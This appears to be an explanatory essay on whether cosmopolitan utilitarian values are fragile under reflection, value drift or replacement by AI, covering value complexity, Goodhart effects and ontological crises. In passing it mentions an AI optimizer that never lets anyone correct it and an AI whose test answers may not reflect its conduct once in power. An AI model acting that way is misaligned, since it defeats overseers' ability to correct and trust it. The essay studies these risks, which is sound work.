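# Whether Cosmopolitan Utilitarian Values Are Fragile Under Reflection, Drift or Replacement

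## What are these values, and what would it mean for them to be fragile?

People with cosmopolitan utilitarian values want the world to contain much good conscious experience and little bad, regardless of whose it is. Utilitarians think the right thing to do is whatever produces the most wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. "Cosmopolitan" means that "everyone" includes any animals, aliens and computer programs that can feel. People with these values have an interest in whether the values will last, and in how much would be lost if they lasted only in a distorted form.

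The question came up in April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) argued that a utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer AI systems that share human preferences to AI systems that do not. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems share human aims), disagreed in the comments. In a parenthetical remark, he said he thinks "cosmopolitan utilitarian-ish values aren't fragile", though he added that he had barely thought about the cases under discussion. Barnett kept asking why a utilitarian should fear replacement by AI more than any other big change in who runs the world. They did not settle the question, partly because of the vocabulary they used.

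### What the values contain

Shah's phrase packs together several commitments, and plenty of people hold some of them without the others.

Someone who is impartial in the cosmopolitan sense gives pain in a pig, an alien or an emulation (a human mind copied onto a computer) the same weight as equal pain in a neighbour. Barnett attributes part of his sympathy for AI systems to "generic cosmopolitanism about moral value". He contrasts this with human species preservationism, whose adherents want the human species to continue regardless of the effect on overall wellbeing. In his example, a species preservationist would delay a cure for ageing by a hundred years, even though billions of people would die early, if the delay cut the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. A cosmopolitan might also accept the delay, but would first ask who or what would live in the universe if humans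 went extinct.

The values are also about experience, so they exclude much that people care about. Barnett observes that utilitarians generally favour intervening in wild habitats to improve animals' lives, while most people would rather keep the habitats natural. Wanting to save a wetland for its own sake, rather than for what its creatures feel, may be a perfectly good value, but it is not a cosmopolitan utilitarian one.

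Scope-sensitive people give weight to an outcome in proportion to how many beings it affects and how much. A donor who would give twenty pounds after a flood whether it drove out a hundred families or a hundred thousand is generous but not scope-sensitive. The difference hardly shows in ordinary life, but it becomes clear if we imagine a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy. A person who wants everyone to be happy, but stops caring about further happy lives after the first ten billion, would leave nearly all of that galaxy unused without regret.

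The "-ish" includes people who are not strict utilitarians. Strict utilitarians do whatever maximizes total wellbeing, and Barnett notes that, with birth rates falling, this could plausibly mean forcing people to have children. Most people who care about the happiness of strangers would refuse. They accept impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's good, but are unwilling to harm some people for the greater good. They still roughly hold utilitarian values, and this rough version is the one Shah said isn't fragile.

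### Wellbeing, populations and moral facts

"Good experience" leaves open what makes an experience, or a life, good. Hedonists hold that a life goes well or badly only because of how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are, which philosophers call their valence. For a hedonist, an evening watching a silly film is good for you only to the extent that you enjoy it. On preference accounts, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. A runner who is miserable for most of a marathon may still be better off for finishing, because she wanted to finish. Objective-list theorists think that some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Parents who make a sulking child learn to read are thinking this way, at least if they would insist even for a child who would never enjoy reading.

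The accounts disagree sharply in strange cases. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious beings who get satisfaction from making paperclips, and says he finds the wish for a paperclip about as worthy as the wish for a luxury wristwatch. A hedonist would count the beings' satisfaction and ignore the paperclips. A preference theorist would count the fulfilled wishes, and as Barnett points out, it should then matter much less whether the beings are conscious. An objective-list theorist would look for friendship and knowledge, and might find little of either in these lives. The values defined above are closest to hedonism, though someone who puts happiness high on an objective list also roughly holds them. A preference utilitarian does not hold them if they would be content with a galaxy of unfeeling machines that all get what they want.

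Wellbeing also has to be combined across people. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, someone with the total view counts the child's happiness as a reason in favour, in addition to the parents' joy. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist whatever the couple decides, does not. The choice of view can reverse which of two populations ranks higher. Ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 8 have a total of 80 billion, while a hundred billion people at a level of 1 have a total of 100 billion. The larger population is better on the total view but worse on a view based on average wellbeing. Yet people who hold either view could sincerely say that they want much good experience and little bad.

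A dispute about the nature of moral claims underlies these questions. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive. A moral realist thinks there is a fact of the matter that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so at least one sister is mistaken, much as she might be mistaken about whether lobsters have nerves. An anti-realist thinks there is no such fact, and that if the sisters still disagree after agreeing about the nerves, it is because they care about different things.

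Realists and anti-realists may interpret the same change of values differently. If careful thinkers one after another gave up caring about everyone's experience, a realist could conclude that the values had been mistaken and that nothing of worth had been lost. An anti-realist with cosmopolitan values could simply regret the change. But neither position settles how values will change. A realist can accept that some beings would know the moral truth and be unmoved by it, and an anti-realist can expect wide agreement because the minds in question are alike.

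### Two things people mean by "fragile"

Calling a value fragile may be a claim about its persistence, meaning whether agents who have changed, or who replace the original ones, still hold it. It may instead be a claim about its error tolerance, meaning how good an outcome remains, by the original value, when people with a slightly different value shape it. Shah's remark reads most naturally as a claim about persistence, since he offered it as part of his reason for expecting altered humans to have values close to his. When the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls human value fragile, he means that it has little error tolerance.

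The two properties are independent. For many centuries, Jewish scribes have copied the Torah by hand on the principle that a scroll missing a single letter is unfit for use until someone repairs it. Their aim has persisted, but it tolerates almost no error. A town council that wants leafy streets is in the opposite position. If the contractor misreads the order and plants lime trees instead of maples, the council still gets nearly everything it wanted, but it may drop the aim after the next election if people who care more about parking take over.

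A little algebra shows why it is a mistake to look at only one of the two. Write *p* for the chance that whoever is in charge later holds something close to the original value. Write *t* for the fraction of the best attainable outcome that they then bring about, as the original holders would score it. And write *b* for the fraction that comes about anyway when nobody in charge holds the value, as a by-product of other aims. The expected worth of the future, as a share of the best case, is then

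*pt* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

In an invented example where *b* is zero, a value that is 90 per cent likely to persist but keeps only 1 per cent of its worth under a small error gives 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent of the best case. A value that is only 10 per cent likely to persist but keeps 90 per cent of its worth gives 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. The second gives ten times as much, even though it will probably disappear. However, *b* need not be zero. Barnett's paperclip makers produce good experience without aiming at it, which would make *b* positive, but beings with other aims might produce a great deal of misery in the same way, which would make it negative. An error of the wrong kind could make *t* negative too.

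Some people who hold these values find a low *t* plausible. Another participant in the discussion of Barnett's post guessed that even if two agents each maximised good experiences as they understood them, one agent's results could be worth a hundred times less per unit of computing power by the other's standards, "maybe more". That would be a *t* of 0.01 or lower, even though both agents still held the same broadly described value. He gave no derivation, but his guess illustrates how these values could have persistence without error tolerance.

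Much depends on what "broadly described" means. If the value is some concern for good experience wherever it occurs, a wide range of successors will hold it, but they may differ from one another by that factor of a hundred. If the description also specifies which experiences are best and how they trade off against pain, anyone who holds the value will do well by its standards, but far fewer successors will hold it. Barnett complained in the exchange that Shah seemed to have a narrower and more fragile version in mind than his own. Whoever claims that the values are safe has to use one description throughout. Otherwise it is easy to establish persistence for the loose version and error tolerance for the narrow one, then conclude that a single version has both properties when neither does.

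Cosmopolitan values are also different from the values that humans happen to have now, a distinction Barnett pressed on Shah. Human tastes, customs and loyalties could change almost beyond recognition, and someone who cares only about how much good experience there is might not object. Few people are total utilitarians today, so utilitarian values could persist without becoming popular.

### Reflection, drift and replacement

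Reflection can change values through argument, new information or good advice. For example, a student stops eating chickens after reading an argument about their suffering that she cannot answer. Drift is a change over time that nobody chose by reasoning. Ten years later, the same student has a mortgage and notices that she no longer gives to charity, though nobody persuaded her to stop. Replacement happens when different beings come to hold power, as when she dies and her son takes over the family's money and does as he likes with it.

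Drift and reflection are ways values change, while replacement is a change in who holds power, so replacement can occur together with either of the other two. When a new generation replaces the old one, its values may differ because its members thought harder or because fashions changed. An AI system that took over from humans could then reflect for a thousand years.

Reflection is the easiest of the three to experiment on. Psychologists can give people an argument, or time to think, and compare their judgements before and after. They can also question professional ethicists. But no experiment lasts longer than a small part of one life, and for the far future, as the participant who made the hundredfold guess put it, what matters is how far altruistic people's views converge or diverge after they have thought for "extremely long durations".

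It is also hard to say what would count as losing a value to reflection. The same man wrote that he does not ultimately care about a simplified total utilitarianism, but about whatever preferences he would endorse on reflection. He cannot lose his values by reflecting well, because he already values whatever that reflection would lead him to endorse. Someone committed to good experience as such could lose that commitment even by reflecting well, so she might reasonably be wary of arguments.

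For drift, the useful evidence comes from surveys that follow the same people for years, comparisons between generations, and the history of moral ideas. Models of selection also help, since a value can fade without anyone changing their mind if the people who hold it have fewer children or end up with less money. The historical record covers much more time than psychological studies do, but it is still short compared with the timescales the question involves. The same commenter expects human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than they did in the last two thousand.

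There is much less evidence about replacement. Human generations have replaced one another many times, and there are records of what followed, but no other kind of being has ever taken over from humans. Researchers can question present-day AI systems about their values, though a system's answers in a test may be a poor guide to what it would do with power. Nobody can yet question emulations or aliens. The remaining approach is to ask what causes humans to hold these values and whether the beings that replaced them would share those causes.

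### Simple, convergent and not contingent

People who think cosmopolitan values will last often call them simple, convergent, or not contingent, as if these meant much the same thing. A value is simple if a short description picks it out. It is convergent if many agents reach it from different starting points. It is contingent if it depends on particular causes that could easily have been absent.

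Simplicity and convergence are separate properties. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is about as simple as a goal can be, but hardly anyone has ever arrived at it. The camera eye is very complicated, yet octopuses and vertebrates evolved it separately. Convergence also differs from non-contingency, though this difference is harder to see. A trait can be close to inevitable in one kind of creature and missing from another. Humans would still like sugar if history had produced different empires and religions, but cats cannot taste sweetness at all.

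Barnett and Shah ran into this difficulty. Barnett said in the comments that the human level of utilitarianism is "likely not very contingent", meaning that it is not unusually high compared with the level in other intelligent beings. Shah took "contingent" to be about history, whether humans might easily have gone without utilitarianism, and for several exchanges could not find the argument that Barnett insisted he had made. Once he saw the misunderstanding, Shah said it seemed quite plausible that utilitarianism was not very contingent in human history. He was unsure about AI systems that do not share human preferences, but leaned towards thinking it more contingent for them, because he suspects that feeling pleasure and pain, and having empathy, are a large part of why any humans are utilitarians. These views are consistent, because if human thinkers came to utilitarianism independently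 in several places, it would look less contingent among humans, but we would have learned little about minds that feel neither pleasure nor pain.

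## Is good conscious experience a simple thing to value?

Barnett calls "try to create lots of good conscious experiences" a fairly simple directive, and he treats its simplicity as a reason to expect other intelligent beings to adopt it. Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science, helps to test whether the directive is simple. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but they have low complexity because a short program generates them.

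No general method exists for finding the shortest program. Writing a short description of a value proves that it is simple, but the only evidence that a value is complex is usually that every attempt to compress it has failed.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

According to LessWrong's *Complexity of Value*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no small set of rules sums up what people care about. The page supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's open-ended list of things that many people value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. One hypothesis is that this variety arose because natural selection gave our ancestors many separate drives, which still operate regardless of the reproductive purpose they once served.

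Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that reducing the whole list to happiness looks plausible only while the agent pursuing happiness is weak. A little more freedom often makes people happier, so a weak agent that wanted only happiness might give them more of it. A powerful agent could produce more happiness in other ways, such as filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness. If you think that outcome would be a loss, you value freedom as more than a means to happiness.

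Yudkowsky also expects such reductions to fail for a general reason: most long strings have no short description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. This understates his case, because 1 in 1,024 is roughly the share that can be shortened by ten bits, and ten bytes is eighty bits. The true share is below one in 10²³. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked at random. Planetary positions fill thick almanacs, yet they follow from a few lines of mechanics. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a short formula for human values, although the messy history of human drives makes one unlikely.

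Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. Yudkowsky accepts that a very small program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. Running the program would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard billions of thinking species. Values could therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be too complicated for anyone to write down.

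A cosmopolitan utilitarian can accept most of this as a description of humans in general. She keeps the pleasure on Frankena's list, adds the absence of suffering, and treats the other items as means. The LessWrong page grants that this is coherent, because the morally relevant values might be a small and manageable subset of what people want. She may even welcome the universe of happy brains, as long as they really are happy.

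Another of Yudkowsky's examples is harder for her to answer. He imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests a universe full of tiny Q-learning algorithms (simple programs that learn from a numerical reward), all receiving high rewards. After some correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a person living in a convincing simulation. Then it asks what makes a human relationship a good one. Each of his answers adds information that did not follow from the earlier ones.

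A hedonist doesn't object to simulated friends who make people happy, and if she is consistent, she doesn't object to wireheading either. Her value is therefore simpler to specify than the one Yudkowsky has in mind. She still has to address his first case, because she needs to know whether the tiny programs feel anything.

### What a full specification has to contain

On the total view, hedonists can write their value as

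*V* = Σᵢ ∫ *v*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*.

In words, the formula adds up the valence *v* of the experience of each conscious being *i* at every moment *t* of its life, then adds together the totals for all beings. The formula is short only because *i* and *v* stand for things that nobody has yet defined.

The list of beings that count, *i*, is hard to specify. "Anything with a brain" excludes emulations, while "anything that processes information" includes thermostats. The valence *v* is no easier. A programmer can raise a learning program's reward from 10 to 100 by editing one line. If valence were just that number, the edit would make the program's life ten times better, which hardly anyone believes. A full specification has to include what else would need to change for the program's life to be that much better.

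The formula also multiplies intensity by duration, but someone could reasonably combine them differently. With simple multiplication, a hundred minutes of pain at level 1 scores 100 and five minutes at level 10 scores 50, so the mild pain is worse overall. If you think severe pain is disproportionately bad and square the level first, the mild pain still scores 100 but the severe pain scores 500. Duration also depends on whose clock you use. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain might live through a subjective year in about nine hours of ordinary time.

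Experiences are also hard to count and add up. If two computers run the same emulation in step, it is unclear whether there are two experiences or one. If there are two, we might wonder whether a single computer with circuits twice as thick also produces two. In an infinite universe with infinitely many happy beings and infinitely many miserable ones, the total value of their experiences is undefined, because it depends on the order in which we add them.

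Many of these choices add little to the length of the specification. In a language that already has words for experience and time, specifying whether identical copies count separately takes one bit. But ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 different versions of the value, all equally short. Two agents could therefore hold different values, even if both values are simple and both agents describe theirs as maximizing good experience. Consciousness and valence themselves are likely to take the most bits to specify, and how many they take depends on what consciousness is.

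### If consciousness is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category whose boundaries exist whether or not anyone draws them. Gold is the standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons and chemists on different planets could arrive at the category independently. "Weed" is not a natural kind. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a full definition would have to describe the tastes of gardeners.

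If consciousness is a natural kind, as gold is, then a specification of good conscious experience could be short, since it would only have to state the property that conscious systems share. It might be shorter still if consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world that cannot be reduced to matter, as some philosophers think. But valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, would also have to be a natural kind. Even if consciousness has a precise definition, pleasant experiences such as relief, amusement and the warmth of a bath might have little in common except that we want them to continue.

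Scientists who study pleasure and pain rely mostly on what people report and on how much an animal will give up to obtain or avoid something, and can then look for brain activity that accompanies the reports or choices. This is a sensible way to study creatures we already assume have feelings, but it doesn't establish what valence would be in a mind built differently. More ambitious proposals identify valence with a mathematical property of a conscious state. A 2016 proposal builds on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system form a single causal whole, and its author claimed that it made testable predictions. As of 2026, no proposal has given researchers an agreed measure of valence, and integrated information theory is itself disputed. A successful measure would support the view that the value is simple, because it would replace *v* with a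 definition that any competent scientist could find.

### When the concept breaks down

The philosopher François Kammerer thinks we should expect bad news instead. His *Ethics without sentience* is about phenomenal consciousness, meaning states that there is something it is like to be in, such as a sharp pain in the knee. He assumes materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary material processes. Yet conscious states strongly seem to be more than that. A materialist can conclude that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, a view called illusionism. Or she can say that it exists and is some material process, in which case introspection misleads us about its nature.

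On the first option, a value stated in terms of conscious experience refers to nothing. On the second, Kammerer argues that consciousness is still unlikely to have special moral importance. One reason is that a material process can have vague boundaries, so there may be no fact about whether a borderline creature is conscious. Another is that our certainty that pain is bad came from introspection, which seemed to show it directly but misled us about the nature of pain. He compares the role of sentience in ethics to that of God's will in earlier times, when people agreed that they must obey it but disagreed widely about what it was.

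A reader who rejects materialism can ignore this argument, but illusionists have to respond to it. *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* argues that they must either keep the link between consciousness and value, which might commit them to revising their moral views, perhaps uncomfortably, or justify denying it, which is not easy. Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, prefers to deny the link. He argues that if illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness was never what made anything valuable, so discovering that it doesn't exist changes nothing in ethics, and we should simply rephrase the question of which animals are conscious. Dung has since defended the moral importance of sentience against Kammerer's argument, but Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, maintains that the problem remains.

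Someone could rephrase the question in several ways. If she used to care about felt pain, she might now care about frustrated desires, or about whatever brain states cause people to say that they hurt. These two criteria would often give the same result for dogs, but they might give completely different results for a chess program, which could arguably have desires but has nothing like the human brain state. She can't work out from her original value which replacement to choose. If she chooses the one that refers to human brains, the specification becomes long because it has to describe the relevant parts of a human brain.

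*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of predicament an ontological crisis. An ontology is the model an agent uses to represent its surroundings, and a crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc imagines a machine that models the world using only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it represents as the movement of atoms. If its new model is a quantum one with no atoms in it, the machine cannot tell which states of the world satisfy its goal.

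De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the old and new models. The agent works out which old states each new state might correspond to, and with what probabilities, then gives the new state the average of their old scores, weighted by those probabilities. With a good translation, the agent should be able to convert a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action would do, convert the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should work in reverse, and the two models should also predict the same sensations. A search program then looks for the translation with the smallest total mismatch.

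He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor, and matched the new middle square about equally to the two old inner squares. The goal survived, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new middle square a score of about 0.5. A value can therefore survive an ontological crisis but end up with cases that half count, and vague boundaries of consciousness might also produce such cases.

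But the corridor case is easy because the agent can see the right-hand end both before and after the discovery. I can observe only my own pain, and I infer yours from your behaviour and from how much your brain resembles mine. Those clues no longer help in the strange cases where a translation would be most useful. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and does not claim to have solved the general problem. The method also takes too much computation for large models.

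*Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the idea to pleasure and pain. In our everyday model of the world, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person, but physics contains only particles and no such labels. Humans avoid a crisis by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics only when they need it. The essay warns that this may stop working if minds can run as vast numbers of copies or merge into groups with no clear boundaries, and that there may be no principled way to translate our values from the everyday model into the terms of physics.

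One commenter replied that learning that apples consist of atoms had not made it any harder to eat them. Most everyday concepts do remain usable after such discoveries. But when someone else asked for a case in which the problem causes real moral difficulty, another reader asked when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, and which animals can. People who agree that pain is bad already answer those questions differently. If illusionism is true, they might still disagree even if they knew all the facts.

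### Are simple values common values?

If good experience turns out to have a short specification, some people would use a simplicity prior to argue that many minds will value it. A simplicity prior is a way of assigning probabilities before looking at any evidence. It gives a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to describe a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a goal that takes ten fewer bits to describe than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight.

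However, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That amount hardly matters for enormous objects, but for short goals it can matter more than anything else. Suppose a language has a built-in word for pleasure, so that "maximize good experience" takes 40 bits and "maximize paperclips" takes 50. The first goal then has 1,024 times the weight of the second. In a language with built-in shapes and no word for any feeling, the first might take 80 bits while the second still takes 50, which favours paperclips by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

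For a mind, the relevant language is presumably its own set of concepts. A creature that feels pleasure needs almost nothing more to form the concept, while a creature that doesn't would have to build it from other concepts. Shah made a similar point in his exchange with Barnett. He thinks humans are utilitarians in large part because of pleasure, pain and empathy. He would have agreed with Barnett if he thought the main reason was that utilitarianism is simple to express in concepts that humans and AI systems share.

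Even in a favourable language, simplicity makes a goal more likely than any particular complicated one, but not likely overall. A 40-bit goal has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and there are a huge number of other short goals, such as making as many cubes as possible. Minds also get their goals from evolution, upbringing or training, rather than by drawing them from a simplicity prior, and those processes favour some simple goals over others.

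Barnett and Shah debated this using pyramids as an analogy. Barnett observed that humans are not very obsessed with building pyramids, so our level of interest is probably nothing special, and aliens or AI systems might easily be as interested as we are, or more so. He added that pyramids are simple enough that many civilisations would stumble upon them, and that creating good experiences is a similarly simple aim, at least for conscious beings. On this view, the small number of human utilitarians is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that other beings would not have to be unusual to be as utilitarian as we are.

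Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. He expected AI systems to build fewer pyramids than humans, because humans presumably had particular reasons for building them that AI systems may not share. His guess was "maybe pyramids were especially easy to build historically". Barnett answered that the comparison should be about the future, when it won't matter to humans or AI systems that pyramids were once easy to build. He concluded that someone who wanted as many pyramids as possible would then have no strong reason to prefer humans. Shah replied that no human, as far as he knew, cares about maximizing pyramids, whereas some humans are utilitarians.

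Shah has the stronger argument. People in Egypt and Mexico built pyramids because they wanted tombs and temples, and a tall pile of stone stays up if it is wide at the bottom. Gravity explains the shared shape, which is very little evidence of what the builders ultimately wanted. Simplicity helped only because their circumstances pushed them towards that particular simple shape. For good experience, the most obvious push comes from feeling pleasure and pain oneself, and from minding when others are in pain. Barnett thinks AI systems would probably feel both, and Shah is less sure. If they did not, the value's simplicity would give them hardly any more reason to adopt it than to adopt another simple goal, such as making cubes.

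## How much is lost if values are slightly wrong?

Suppose the beings who run the far future care about good experience but understand it a little differently from today's utilitarians. The loss then depends on *t*, the fraction of the best attainable outcome that they achieve by today's utilitarians' standard. Yudkowsky thinks *t* could be close to zero. He argues that human values have several essential parts, and that minds lacking even one of them could create a nearly worthless future. LessWrong's reference page compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

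### Boredom, reality and consciousness

Yudkowsky imagines minds with nearly all of our values. One of them lacks only boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has fallen in love, helped a friend and made a great discovery, though it has done none of these things. A third wants everything that people want, except that it doesn't care whether anyone experiences it, so it fills the galaxy with unconscious machines doing excellent science. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last case is possible.)

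Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be highly intelligent and never get bored. An agent that wants the best results has to try different things for a while, but it can stop looking once it has found the best option. A commuter who has tested every route to work, for example, might take the fastest one for the next twenty years. Humans also want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky considers this desire an accident of how we evolved and expects most possible minds to lack it. If only minds without this desire remained, none of them would work to restore variety.

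A hedonist can accept the first two futures, because repetition and illusion don't make an experience less pleasant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *An even deeper atheism* that various friends of his hold such views. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal future would be almost worthless, and they are in much the same position as paperclip maximizers.

A hedonist loses everything if the future contains no conscious experience. If she thinks identical experiences count only once, she also loses nearly everything in a future that repeats one experience a trillion times, because the repeats add no value. Another hedonist who agrees with her on everything else but counts each repeat would value that same future a trillion times as much.

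Carlsmith draws a general lesson from Yudkowsky's examples, which is that a powerful agent pushing as hard as it can for slightly wrong values tends to produce something worthless or horrible. The lesson applies to any two agents. By this reasoning, if your values differ slightly from your sister's, you should expect little from a universe that she has spent a billion years perfecting. You should even worry about your future self, whose values may have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith disagrees and expects plenty of humans to create something much better than a universe of paperclips, but he wants to know why the argument works against AI systems and not against people.

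### Why small differences might grow

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Extremal Goodhart is the version about extremes: two measures that agree in ordinary cases come apart when someone pushes one of them to its maximum. Suppose that a hedonist and a preference utilitarian are each deciding how to spend the same resources, and that their options have these invented scores:

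| Use of the resources | Pleasure | Fulfilled wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat toothaches | 3 | 3 |
| Pay off debts | 5 | 6 |
| Cure depression | 9 | 8 |
| Build minds that feel constant bliss and want almost nothing | 1,000 | 1 |
| Build unfeeling minds that want trivial things and get them | 0 | 1,000 |

With today's technology, the hedonist and the preference utilitarian have only the first three options. Both cure depression, and anyone watching would conclude that they have the same values. When technology makes the last two options possible, they choose different ones, though neither has changed her mind about anything. The hedonist gets nothing from the preference utilitarian's choice, and the preference utilitarian gets a thousandth of what she wanted from the hedonist's. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through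 the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

Carlsmith's own statement of the argument is more abstract. Two value systems may agree closely about the outcomes that people can reach now. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger set of outcomes, and across most of that set the two systems' rankings may be unrelated. If so, you should expect the best outcome by one standard to score about the same by the other as an outcome picked at random. That score is about zero, because a random arrangement of matter almost certainly contains no happy minds.

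The complete breakdown is the doubtful step, and Carlsmith says someone needs to explain when and why it would happen. It doesn't always happen. A utilitarian who undervalues the pleasure of music by a tenth but gets everything else right will still produce a vast amount of pleasure, however powerful she becomes. Someone who values music properly will lose at most a tenth of what he wanted.

A short proof makes this more general. Let *U* be the right way of scoring outcomes and *V* the slightly wrong one, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε on any outcome within reach. Let *x* be the best outcome according to *U* and *y* the best according to *V*. Then

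*U*(*y*) ≥ *V*(*y*) − ε ≥ *V*(*x*) − ε ≥ *U*(*x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the two scores are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because *y* is the best outcome by *V*. If the best outcome scores 100 and the two scores never differ by more than 3, an agent with the wrong values will still achieve at least 94, no matter how hard it tries to maximize them. The options in the table don't meet this condition, because the two scores differ by at most 1 in the first three rows but by 999 and 1,000 in the last two. The danger therefore comes from values that are close to the right ones in familiar cases but far from them in unfamiliar ones, not from values that are slightly different everywhere.

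### What counts as a slight difference?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small error because each leaves something out completely, as if someone describing faces had forgotten to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes milder mistakes, and most of the faces it produces look like faces. Grace suspects that AI systems that learn human values this way would also get them only mildly wrong. We might then recognise the future they made as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one possible.

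Her objection also applies to human successors. Children learn their parents' values mostly from examples, so they are more likely to care a bit less about fish than to forget that it matters whether anyone is conscious.

However, a concept learned from examples can fail at the extremes. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible, the result looks more like noise than a picture unless they restrict the search to fairly natural images. A network that recognises cats in photographs may therefore give its highest cat score to a very strange image. Similarly, a successor that understands everyday happiness well could be badly wrong about the happiest possible mind.

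As the image experiments suggest, the way an agent pursues its goal can matter as much as how close the goal is to the right one. People who responded to Grace made this point, saying that nobody can judge whether a value is fragile without specifying which errors might occur and what would happen next. The worst case is an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option it can find and never lets anyone correct it. AI safety researchers have proposed a milder alternative, the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of an ordinary range of actions. It seldom does anything bizarre, so it is less likely to reach outcomes where its values are badly wrong. Grace adds that if AI systems gain influence gradually, people may be able to correct the errors as they appear. The outcome would then depend on whether the corrections keep pace with the errors.

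But a utilitarian loses a lot of value by being mild. If the hedonist in the table avoids all strange new options, she won't build unfeeling minds by mistake, but she won't build the blissful ones either. She will cure depression, which scores 9 out of a possible 1,000.

Another difficulty is that "slightly" implies a distance, and nobody has an agreed way to measure the distance between two values. Two ideas that seem close together to us may be far apart in the concepts of a different mind. One participant in the discussion offered a toy model in which the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Near the best outcome, the loss is roughly

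½ Σᵢ λᵢ*d*ᵢ²,

where *d*ᵢ is how far the actual outcome is from the best one in direction *i*, and λᵢ is how sharply value falls off in that direction. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and an error moves the result by 0.1. If λ is 2 in that direction, the loss is 0.01, which hardly matters. If λ is 200, the loss is 1, and nothing remains.

The man who proposed the model said that it has a long list of problems. One is that the formula describes small movements near the best outcome, while Yudkowsky's examples are futures far from it. But the model helps explain how Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right. A hedonist loses nothing if her successors' happy minds prefer jazz to opera, but she might lose everything if the successors are slightly wrong about which physical processes can feel anything.

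### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how many of the futures in which humanity survives would be nearly as good as possible. Their benchmark is the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things might go. A eutopia has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. They define these percentages with gambles, so a future has 50 per cent of the best feasible value if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

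Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live more or less as they like. There are no wars, nature has recovered, and hardly any animals or digital minds suffer. Its inhabitants could still have lost most of the achievable value through one mistake, even though most people would consider this society a triumph, and they might never notice. They may have stayed around one star when they could have filled galaxies, or banned the best kinds of experience because they seemed unnatural. They may have given digital minds lives that are tolerable but much worse than they could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many people in past societies, sometimes even the victims, did not see that practices such as slavery were wrong.

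They suggest that one mistake can do so much damage because a future's value may be the product of many factors. Suppose there are eight factors, each scored between 0 and 1. If every score is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, which is already too low for a mostly-great future. If every score is 0.8, the product is 0.17. If seven scores are 0.9 and one is zero, the product is zero. The average scores in these three cases are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.79, so they don't reflect how much value is lost.

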